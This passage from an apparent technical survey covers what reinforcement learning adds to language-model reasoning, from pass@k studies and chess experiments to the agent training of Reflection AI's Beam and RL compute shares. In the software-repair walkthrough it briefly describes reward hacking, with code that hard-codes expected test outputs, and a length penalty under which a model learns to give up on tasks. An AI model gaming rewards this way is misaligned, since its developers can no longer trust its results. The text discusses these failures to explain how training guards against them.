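After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on the new ones. Most of the later improvement did not carry over to new problems, so a run with more training problems might have lost less coverage.

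RL can raise a model's average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) while lowering its average chance of solving it at least once in k attempts (pass@k). Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to about 48%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to about 61% because the model now usually fails problem B in all 256 attempts.

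Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one the starting model had not solved.

They then measured how well the base model could predict the RL model's answers to two AIME problems. The base model assigned those answers about the same probability per token as the more typical of its own answers. They conclude that the RL models' reasoning was already present in the base models, and that current RL methods remain bounded by what the base model can do. With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number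 of attempts.

The measurements support part of this conclusion, since they show that RL on this scale mostly makes success more reliable and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. But 1,024 samples are too few to distinguish a solution that the base model never produces from one that it produces once in 100,000 attempts. The token-by-token measure has a similar weakness, since a long answer can consist of individually likely tokens and still be extremely rare. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would eventually let a model solve problems that its base model cannot.

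### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With many attempts, a model can also be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed problems that looked easy to guess and checked the hardest remaining ones by hand. The base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for five of the six problems with a clear verdict, and the RL model did so for four of six. These checks suggest that luck does not explain most of the base model's successes, but they cover very few problems.

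Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, modified pass@k to count a problem as solved only if at least one of the $k$ answers has both the right result and correct, complete reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL, and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each solution several times.

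On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the RL model stayed ahead under the stricter measure, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The RL model's advantage was much smaller on other benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the base model reached sound solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, the RL model showed no improvement, perhaps because it had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

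The result depends on the judge. Because the measure requires complete reasoning, RL could raise the score by teaching a model to write out steps that the base model skips. Judging each solution several times reduces random errors but not a consistent bias toward fuller explanations. A judge that occasionally accepts bad reasoning would instead favor the base model, because it would probably accept at least one of hundreds of answers that were correct by luck.

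Wen and colleagues also derive, for sound reasoning in general, the effect that the earlier example of 16 answers showed for checking. Let $p$ be the probability that the model reasons soundly, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, and $\beta$ the chance after unsound reasoning. In a large GRPO group whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantages are

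$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = -\frac{p(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}$$

Training makes sound reasoning more common if it leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does ($\alpha > \beta$). For example, suppose 20% of responses use sound reasoning ($p = 0.2$), which reaches the right answer 90% of the time ($\alpha = 0.9$), while unsound reasoning does so 10% of the time ($\beta = 0.1$). Sound reasoning then has an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound reasoning about −0.36.

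These are averages, so an answer that is right by luck still gets the same advantage as any other right answer. In this example, that advantage is +1.69, and 31% of the right answers come from unsound reasoning. After 180 steps of Wen and colleagues' training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. The formula also doesn't show whether RL creates ability, because sound reasoning would also become more common if RL strengthened reasoning that the base model already produced.

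### Borrowing tokens from the RL model

Pass@k compares finished answers, so it cannot show which changes in the model's writing improved them. To find out, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 problems from AIME 2022 to 2025, with 16 samples per problem. RL raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. The researchers then changed the base model's output in various ways while it was writing and measured how much of the 9.32-point gain each change recovered.

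One possibility was that RL only makes the model favor its most likely answers more strongly. Power sampling imitates this without training. It raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, here the fourth, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. There are too many possible answers to list, so the method starts with one and repeatedly rewrites parts of it, keeping or rejecting each change according to the probabilities.

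Power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of RL's gain on MATH-500 across three base models, but essentially none of it on AIME. Its one apparent success there was raising Qwen3-4B-Base from 9.6% to 13.8% on AIME 2025, but taking the most likely token at each step gave 13.3%. On AIME 2024 it did no better than ordinary sampling, and it lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B-Base in both years.

Zhang and colleagues limited every answer to 8,192 tokens. Power sampling raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, so it might do better with a longer limit. At this length, though, sharpening the base model's output distribution does not explain RL's gains on hard problems.

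They next had the two models generate text together. At each step, both models picked their most likely next token. If the picks differed, the program used the RL model's token; otherwise, it sampled from the base model. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination scored 18.44% and recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%).

One AIME 2025 problem shows how such a change can matter. The task is to count the pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The equation describes two lines, with 51 solutions on one and 67 on the other. The pair (0, 0) lies on both, so the answer is 117 rather than 118. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the base model missed the overlap, while the RL model and the combination both checked for it.

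Every answer from the combination began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, so they tested that word separately. The table gives pass@1 on the 120 problems.

| What changed in the base model's writing | Pass@1 | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.00 | – |
| Begins with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35% |
| Begins with "Alright, I" | 11.61 | 17% |
| Begins with "Alright", then uses the base model's likeliest token wherever the models disagree | 14.74 | 51% |
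| Uses the RL model's likeliest token wherever the models disagree | 18.44 | 90.5% |
| Inserts "Wait" according to a fixed rule | 4.48 | Worse than no change |
| RL model writes everything | 19.32 | 100% |

A single word recovered about a third of the gain without changing the model's weights. The exact share is uncertain because adding "I" after the word halved the effect and the base model's score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. But the result shows that part of RL's benefit came from steering the base model into a way of writing it could already produce.

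The later tokens contributed more, adding 5.2 points beyond the opening. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed every time, about three quarters of the changes were ordinary changes of wording. Only 2.6% were words of opening, pausing or rechecking, a group that includes the reflective words people associate with reasoning models. Inserting "Wait" by rule made the base model worse, although the RL model used the word nearly six times per answer. Using it at the right moments mattered, along with many other choices.

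RL contributed more than the figure "4% of tokens" can suggest. An average answer had about 6,200 tokens, so the RL model made roughly 250 choices in each one, and it had to read all the text so far each time. Choosing a method or noticing a possible error may take only a few words, but the rest of the solution depends on it. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out most of a good solution with this guidance, but not that the guidance is easy to provide or that the base model could have learned to provide it without RL.

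The combination also bears on the crossing curves. Zhang and colleagues drew hundreds of samples per problem and found the following percentages.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, combination | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL | 28.3 | 50.1 | 66.8 |
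| Qwen3-8B, combination | 27.2 | 51.7 | 72.5 |

The base model eventually caught up with the RL model, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The combination kept nearly all of the RL model's first-attempt accuracy and solved more problems in 256 attempts. For the smaller model, the combination's lead over the RL version was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. A drop in pass@k after RL can therefore hide the value of what the model learned. RL taught the model useful choices but also made its answers less varied, and at least some of that loss of variety was unnecessary for the gain in accuracy.

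### Random rewards and the habits of the base model

If RL largely redirects abilities a base model already has, its results should depend on how that model behaves before RL. According to Zhang and colleagues, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found that base models already backtrack and verify their work, much as Liu and colleagues found self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any RL. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) concluded that reasoning models mainly learn when to use such behaviors.

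According to Clay and colleagues, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models with random or even incorrect rewards, and the Qwen models still made large gains in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math also began to reason in computer code more often. Other models did not improve in the same way, so the gains must have come from something particular to Qwen's pre-training.

On average, a random reward should have no effect in the basic policy gradient, because every answer has the same expected reward. Individual batches still change the model in random ways, and clipping can make these changes favour common tokens. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing to an increase once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its rise. Clipping limits how far both tokens fall. The model may therefore drift towards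 what it already tends to write, which helps if its usual approach is good.

Clay and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the training prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied chat prompts. Training on the mathematics problems raised its mathematics scores, but after training on the chat prompts it improved very little on MATH and did worse on AMC.

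The same narrow training damaged an Olmo 3 model that had already gone through SFT. Its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. With broad prompts, all of these abilities collapsed. Clay and colleagues attribute the results to changes in how concentrated the model's answers were. In their account, repeating a few problems strengthened the model's existing tendencies, which helped Qwen and hurt Olmo, while random rewards on many kinds of prompt made the model's output increasingly random.

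These results mean that a higher score after RL is weak evidence about the reward, especially for a Qwen model trained on mathematics, unless researchers also try a random reward. Rewards can still matter for reasoning models. Ettinger and colleagues tested a random reward on Olmo 3 RL-Zero and saw no improvement, so the model's gains in the normal run did depend on rewarding correct answers.

### Problems with no successes to reward

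Clay and colleagues, whose film-quote test showed RL stalling when successes were too rare, ran a similar test in mathematics. They used the same equation with 117 solutions and varied how often the model solved it before RL. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards the correct answer, trained another away from it, and left a third unchanged. They then tried two rewards, one of which depended only on the final answer. The other gave partial credit when a language model found any of five key steps of the solution, with more for later steps. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts.

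| Starting model | Before RL | RL with final-answer reward | RL with step-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Unchanged | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Trained away from the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the step-level reward, the unchanged model went from rarely solving the problem to solving it nearly every time. Partial credit let it strengthen a useful first step before it could complete the solution, then build on that step. Its final solutions combined the steps in ways that differed from the reference solution. The model trained away from the answer also earned more partial credit as training went on, but it never reached 117.

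Clay and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that RL can only select from what the base model already does. The result does show that failure with a sparse reward isn't necessarily a limit of RL itself. But the unchanged model already solved the problem about five times in 128 attempts, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues it could already reach the solution. The experiment also trained and tested on the same problem, so the model could have mastered this equation without getting better at others. Designing the reward also required knowing the solution in advance. For large models, the

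 experiment supports the narrower claim that accurate feedback on intermediate steps can make RL work where rewarding only the result would stall. DeepSeek's trouble with process reward models shows how hard it is to get such feedback across many problems.

A teacher's solutions can also provide the missing successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers per training problem to find which problems each model could barely solve. They then used SFT to train the model on a teacher's solutions to twenty problems: ten that it had solved only after dozens of attempts and ten that it had just failed to solve. They followed this with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty and repeated the cycle three times.

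Across five models and three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The starting models failed on 538 combinations of model and problem. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before, which left 350 failures.

This result does not isolate the effect of RL, though it looks like a direct answer to the crossing curves. The teacher's solutions introduced new methods through SFT, and Cai and colleagues compared the full curriculum only with the starting models and with ordinary RL. Training on the teacher's solutions without RL could show how much each part contributed. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation extends the range of problems a model can solve, but the model they tested had learned from far more solutions.

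The low starting scores are another reason for caution. One of the five models was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from a later version of R1. It was strong enough for Wen and colleagues to use in judging AIME solutions, yet Cai and colleagues measured only 15.2% on MATH-500 and 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem. A tight limit on answer length or a mismatch in format could explain these scores. If so, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer in the required form.

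### Choosing and improving strategies

To tell whether RL invents a method, researchers need to know which methods the model already had, which is hard to find out for a model pre-trained on much of the web. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) created a task with two known methods and controlled which ones each model learned.

The problems used arithmetic on the numbers from 0 to 10, where results wrap around after 10. Some gave a starting number and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. For example, starting from 4, adding 9 gives 13, which wraps around to 2, and multiplying that by 5 gives 10. Each problem renamed the numbers with made-up symbols so the model could not rely on ordinary arithmetic.

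A model could work forward, applying the operations in order, or backward, undoing them from the end. Either method can solve both kinds of problem, but the less natural one requires setting up and solving an equation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on examples of forward reasoning, backward reasoning, or both, using problems with two to five steps. They then applied GRPO with a reward for the final answer. The table shows the percentage correct on problems with six to nine steps.

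| Methods in the SFT examples | Question asks for | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Result | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward only | Starting number | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | Result | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward only | Starting number | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | Result | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Both | Starting number | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

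At first, the model that had learned both methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of RL, it used forward reasoning when the question asked for the result and backward reasoning when it asked for the starting number. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection, and it caused most of the improvement. Uniform sharpening could not have done the same, because raising two equal probabilities to the same power leaves them equal. The reward supplied information about which method worked for each kind of question.

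RL also made an existing method more accurate. The backward-only model improved from 38.9% to 96.0% at finding starting numbers, but only when it trained on the longer problems. If each step succeeds independently, its accuracy per step rose from about 88% to 99.5%.

That calculation makes reliability hard to separate from ability. At 88% per step, a model would complete a 100-step solution about three times in a million attempts. At 99.5%, it would succeed in more than half. It could then use a method it already knew to solve problems that the starting model could not have solved in any realistic number of samples. Strategy improvement of this kind could matter a great deal for long reasoning, even if RL never taught a new kind of step. However, the experiment only tested solutions of up to 15 steps.

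Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy arise from RL. Models that knew only one method stayed near 10% accuracy on long problems unsuited to that method, close to the 9% expected from guessing randomly among 11 numbers. Nearly all their rewards on those problems may have come from lucky answers, which could not lead them to a better method.

They found a similar limit when they linked problems so that each answer fed into the next. RL taught models to solve chains of three to five problems, but only if the SFT examples had included linked pairs. Models that could solve only the separate problems did not learn to link them. Yuan and colleagues (2025), however, found that RL did combine skills a model already had, so the outcome seems to depend on the task and the starting model.

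The experiment's controls make its results clear but limit how far they generalize. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, trained for at most 1,000 steps, and had just learned to follow one or two fixed patterns. A large base model has seen many more methods and could combine them in ways that this task doesn't allow. The study shows that selection and improvement are enough to produce large gains, but not that they are the only ways large models gain.

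### Surfacing unlikely moves in chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled the pre-training as well. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles in which each position has one best move. A model received a reward of 1 only if it found every move in the solution.

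Chess positions have few legal moves, so the researchers could estimate how likely each model was to play every one. They sampled 128 chains of thought per puzzle and averaged the move probabilities. They could then track the probability of the correct move through training, even when the model rarely chose it.

RL did more than sharpen the SFT model's preferences. Raising the SFT model's move probabilities to a single power reproduced the RL model only moderately well, and the best power varied widely between positions. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred.

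This mixture helps explain why pass@1 can rise without pass@k. RL raises pass@k on puzzles where it uncovers the right move and lowers it on puzzles where it entrenches a wrong one. For models larger than 20 million parameters, RL steadily improved pass@1, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly.

A model can still produce a move with a probability below 5%. At 4%, the move would appear at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time. Raising its probability is therefore compatible with the claim that RL works on what the starting model can already produce. But puzzles often need several correct moves in a row. If three moves each have a probability of 4%, the model finds all three about once in 15,600 attempts, and it would do so within 256 attempts less than 2% of the time. Making each move likely could turn a puzzle that looked unsolvable into one that the model usually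 solves, just as greater accuracy per step can in arithmetic.

Chess probably makes such discoveries easier than language does. A chess position has only a few dozen legal moves, so sampling will often turn up an unlikely one, while a useful idea in a mathematical proof may be one of countless possible sentences. Shen and colleagues also found that RL made the models consider more alternatives but hardly made them look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. The study shows that RL can reverse a model's preferences in particular situations, but not how often this happens in a large language model.

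### How pre-training affects the return on RL

The chess models also allowed Shen and colleagues to measure how pre-training and RL depend on each other, which would be extremely expensive with large language models. They ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pre-training, and fitted a formula for the share of puzzles solved in one attempt:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

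Here $L$ is the model's loss on human games not seen in pre-training, $N$ is its number of parameters, $T$ is its number of pre-training tokens and $C$ is the compute used for RL. The term $f(L)$ is the expected score at a reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g(N, T)$ is the number of points added by each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Models with lower pre-training loss tended to score higher after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 in magnitude, depending on the amount of RL compute. Pre-training on ten times as many tokens also added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Model size had a smaller effect on this gain.

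Within the range of the experiments, the formula predicted runs left out of the fit with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. The error grew to nearly 5 points when Shen and colleagues left out all runs of the 680-million-parameter models, the largest in the fit. The straight-line growth is also only a local approximation, since no score can rise forever. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to approach a plateau. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles and were higher for the better pre-trained models.

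The best share of compute for RL grew with the total budget. Small budgets were best used mostly for pre-training, because RL did little to improve a weak starting model. Under the formula, the best RL share was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. These results apply to success in one attempt. For pass@16, using more of the same compute for pre-training was often better.

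Shen and colleagues then checked whether the pattern held in language models. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model mostly on mathematical text, saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same SFT and RL on mathematics problems. Versions with more pre-training again scored higher after RL and improved faster during it. The experiment used only one model size, far smaller than R1, so it could not test the effect of scale. But it shows that two developers could run the same RL procedure and get very different gains because one had pre-trained its model for longer.

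## Reflection AI's Beam and other agents: RL on completed tasks

A mathematics problem ends when the model gives its answer, but repairing a program or researching a question on the web takes many actions, and the model needs the result of each one to choose the next. A model that works this way is called an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent is, in practice, a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that calls the model, runs the tools the model calls for and returns the results.

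By 2026, developers were training agents with RL at a much larger scale than DeepSeek had used for R1. One of them, Reflection AI, announced its model Beam in October 2026 and later described the training in detail. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token.

### From an answer to a task

A rollout now alternates between the model's text and text from its tools. Write $a_k$ for what the model writes in turn $k$, $o_k$ for the tool output that follows, and $h_k$ for everything before that turn. The probability of a whole rollout $\tau$ with $K$ turns is

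$$p_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)\, P(o_k \mid h_k, a_k)$$

The factor $P$ describes how the computer or website responds, which does not depend on the model's parameters. It therefore drops out of the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \text{average over rollouts of } A(\tau) \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)$$

The model reads the tool outputs, but training code leaves their tokens out of the loss, just as SFT leaves out the prompt. If they were included, a failed rollout would lower the probability of error messages that the computer printed, and a successful one would train the model to write tool outputs itself.

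The advantage $A(\tau)$ usually depends on a single reward at the end of the rollout. To set that reward, a test program can check the files the model leaves behind, or a grader model can compare a report with a known answer. Every action in the rollout then gets the same advantage, including wasted searches and mistakes that the model later corrected.

RL can identify useful actions only by averaging over many rollouts. Suppose a model completes a task about a quarter of the time and takes a certain action in half of its attempts. If the action raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, it takes about 75 attempts to distinguish the effect from chance at two standard errors. If the action raises it by 1 point, it takes about 30,000. The attempts can be spread across different tasks, since a habit such as running the tests before submitting helps with many of them.

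Long tasks also make each attempt expensive. Lambert cites a chart from Microsoft AI of a million rollouts from one day of a production run:

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
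| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A typical software task therefore gives the model hundreds of decisions to make and training one result to learn from.

### One software repair, from prompt to update

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company built repair tasks from the histories of real software projects. An AI agent took a project as it stood before a known change, set up a working copy and wrote a program to test it. Reflection kept the task only if the tests failed before the change and passed after it. Further checks removed tasks whose tests required something the description left out, or accepted an incomplete solution.

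Suppose the task concerns a calendar program that rejects 29 February 2028. One rollout might go as follows:

1. The harness gives the model a description of the fault and a copy of the project in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The model cannot see the original repair or the hidden tests.
2. The model searches for the code that handles dates. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text.
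3. The model finds a line that always gives February 28 days, changes it and runs the project's visible tests. One fails because another function relied on the old behavior, so the model changes that function too.
4. The model submits its changes. A separate environment applies them to a clean copy and runs the hidden tests, so anything else the model altered in its sandbox has no effect.
5. If the tests pass, a grader model looks for reward hacking, such as code that hard-codes the expected outputs, and a repair that cheats counts as a failure. The training program also subtracts a cost for length.
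6. The training program compares the reward with those of other attempts at the same task and updates the model on every token it wrote.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the two successful rollouts have positive advantages and the others negative ones, as in mathematics. The length penalty then gives the shorter success a larger advantage than the longer one. For example, if a valid repair earns 1 and the length penalty is 0.05 for the shorter repair, 0.15 for the longer one and 0.10 for each failure, GRPO's formula gives the shorter repair an advantage of +1.84, the longer one +1.61 and each failure −0.58.

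A length penalty can reward giving up when every attempt fails. If one attempt gives up early with a penalty of 0.02 and the other seven have penalties of 0.10 each, the one that gave up gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only right answer in a group of eight. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that under a naive penalty a model "will just learn to not solve the task". Antonoglou's solution was to run much more RL, until the model learned to be both correct and brief. Reflection also removed tasks on which nearly all attempts failed, which should make groups with no right answer rarer.

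### Why examples and answer pairs are hard to supply

A project's history records the final fix but not the work that led to it. SFT on the fix alone would teach the model what to change in that project, but not how to search unfamiliar code or respond to a failed test. An expert would have to record hundreds of steps to demonstrate the whole process, and SFT's compounding errors get worse as tasks get longer.

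There are also many valid ways to make a repair, and an example shows only one. Reflection, by contrast, checked that its tests would accept equivalent solutions.

Preference pairs have a similar problem. Two attempts at a repair soon reach different states, so judging one better reveals little about which of its hundreds of actions mattered. People would also take a long time to judge each pair. A test program can label attempts automatically, but developers then have to sample those attempts from a model, as in online DPO.

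SFT is still useful as preparation for RL. Reflection AI began with a short SFT phase on successful rollouts from an earlier version of its model, mainly to teach the model the format of conversations and tool calls and to get it to start reasoning.

### Beam's four weeks of RL

Reflection gathered several million tasks and kept nearly one million, in areas such as software, mathematics, science and web search. It then trained Beam for four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, using a method similar to GRPO. The training produced more than 100 million rollouts. Including experiments and evaluations, the project used about 1.3 billion sandboxes, according to Marshall.

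The median rollout took about 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour. A batch of 200 would contain at least one of these slow rollouts 98% of the time, and the GPUs would sit idle if training waited for it. Reflection instead ran generation and training at the same time. The copies of the model that generated text switched to new parameters after every update, even mid-rollout, so a single rollout could contain text from several versions of the model. On average, the tokens came from a policy five updates behind the one in training. Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments with online DPO suggest that a delay of this size does little harm.

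Beam's design caused another mismatch. In most layers, the model sends each token through only 8 of 256 small networks, called experts. The generating and training programs can round numbers slightly differently and so send the same token to different experts, which changes its probability. Reflection recorded the experts chosen during generation and reused them in training.

The company tested the model throughout the run on tasks it had kept out of RL. On DeepSWE, a software benchmark, Beam solved 35% of tasks when 79% of the run was complete and 41% at the end. It also did better than the SFT model at the same output length, so longer answers do not explain the whole gain. The share of competitive programming problems used for training that the model solved reliably rose from about 10% to about 70%.

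Some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of work. Reflection didn't add web-search tasks to RL until 83% of the run was complete. Before then, Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, had risen from 50.1 to 57.9. The SFT data had covered every kind of training task, so the model probably had some search skills before RL began. RL on mathematics, science and programming may have taught it to use them more persistently.

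The run also suggests that RL doesn't always narrow what a model writes. The typical probability of a token in Beam's final answers rose from about 0.78 to 0.94, but in its reasoning it fell slightly, from about 0.53 to 0.50. The mix of tasks changed during the run, and unpredictable wording is not the same as a variety of good solutions. Still, the reasoning did not become more uniform, as it did in the small online runs on mathematics.

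Reflection AI reports that scores rose with no sign of a plateau. That is good evidence that RL improved Beam, but a large RL run does not guarantee a leading model. Beam trailed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model of similar size, on seven of nine benchmarks, according to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the announcement, *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam*. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line, Beam scored 80.1 and DeepSeek scored 90.6. The forecasting company FutureSearch found that Beam ranked 11th of the 12 open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index.

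### RL's share of compute

RL used a small part of R1's compute but more than half of Beam's, measured in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour). Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares the GPU-hours of R1, Beam and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines Lab.

| Model | Pre-training, GPU-hours | RL, GPU-hours | RL relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
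| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 times |

The last ratio is partly an estimate, because Thinking Machines gave the length of pre-training but not the number of GPUs.

GPU-hours overstate RL's share of the arithmetic. In pre-training, the whole text already exists, so a GPU can process thousands of its tokens in parallel. In RL, the model spends much of the time generating text one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU must fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it does little arithmetic with them. Generating many rollouts at once helps, but the GPU still does less arithmetic per hour than in pre-training.

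Beam's pre-training used 21% of the GPUs' maximum arithmetic speed. If its RL had averaged, for illustration, 5%, then 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pre-training would have performed only about 0.4 times as much arithmetic. GPU-hours are still a fair measure of cost, since a developer pays for a GPU whether or not it is calculating.

Whole companies have made similar changes. Lambert cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute fell from 67% to 7% between early 2024 and late 2026, while the share for post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%. Grader models and chain-of-thought monitoring account for some of the increase. According to Lambert, OpenAI says this monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the text it covers.

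Smaller developers can train agents too. The *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report* describes an open system for RL on tool use over many turns, which its developers ran on up to 512 GPUs.

### Predicting the return on more RL

Before spending millions of GPU-hours on RL, a developer would like to know how much it will improve the model. OpenAI's charts for o1 and the chess experiments both showed accuracy rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports a similar long rise.

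Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, instead fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which levels off at a ceiling:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the accuracy after $C$ units of RL compute, $R_0$ is the accuracy before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

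The curve predicts that a training recipe can look better in a short trial and worse in a long run. Suppose two recipes start at 20% accuracy with $B = 1$. One learns quickly but has a ceiling of 50%, and the other learns slowly but has a ceiling of 60%:

| RL compute, GPU-hours | Fast recipe ($A$ = 50%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 2,500) | Slow recipe ($A$ = 60%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
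| 2,500 | 35% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 44% | 40% |
| 30,000 | 48% | 50% |
| 90,000 | 49% | 56% |

In experiments totaling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues found that recipes had different ceilings, but that many details of the algorithm mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fit the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the accuracy at 100,000.

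That forecast was for new problems of the same kind as the training problems, with the recipe held fixed. Beam's developers changed the mixture of tasks five times and added harder software problems late in the run, so a curve fitted to its early weeks might not have predicted the final results. The middle of a sigmoid also looks nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, so a run with no sign of a plateau may still be approaching one. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, lists scaling laws for RL among the questions that published research has largely neglected.

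### On-policy distillation

Developers can also distill an RL-trained model without having the student copy its text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher reads it and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then reduces the reverse KL from the student to the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

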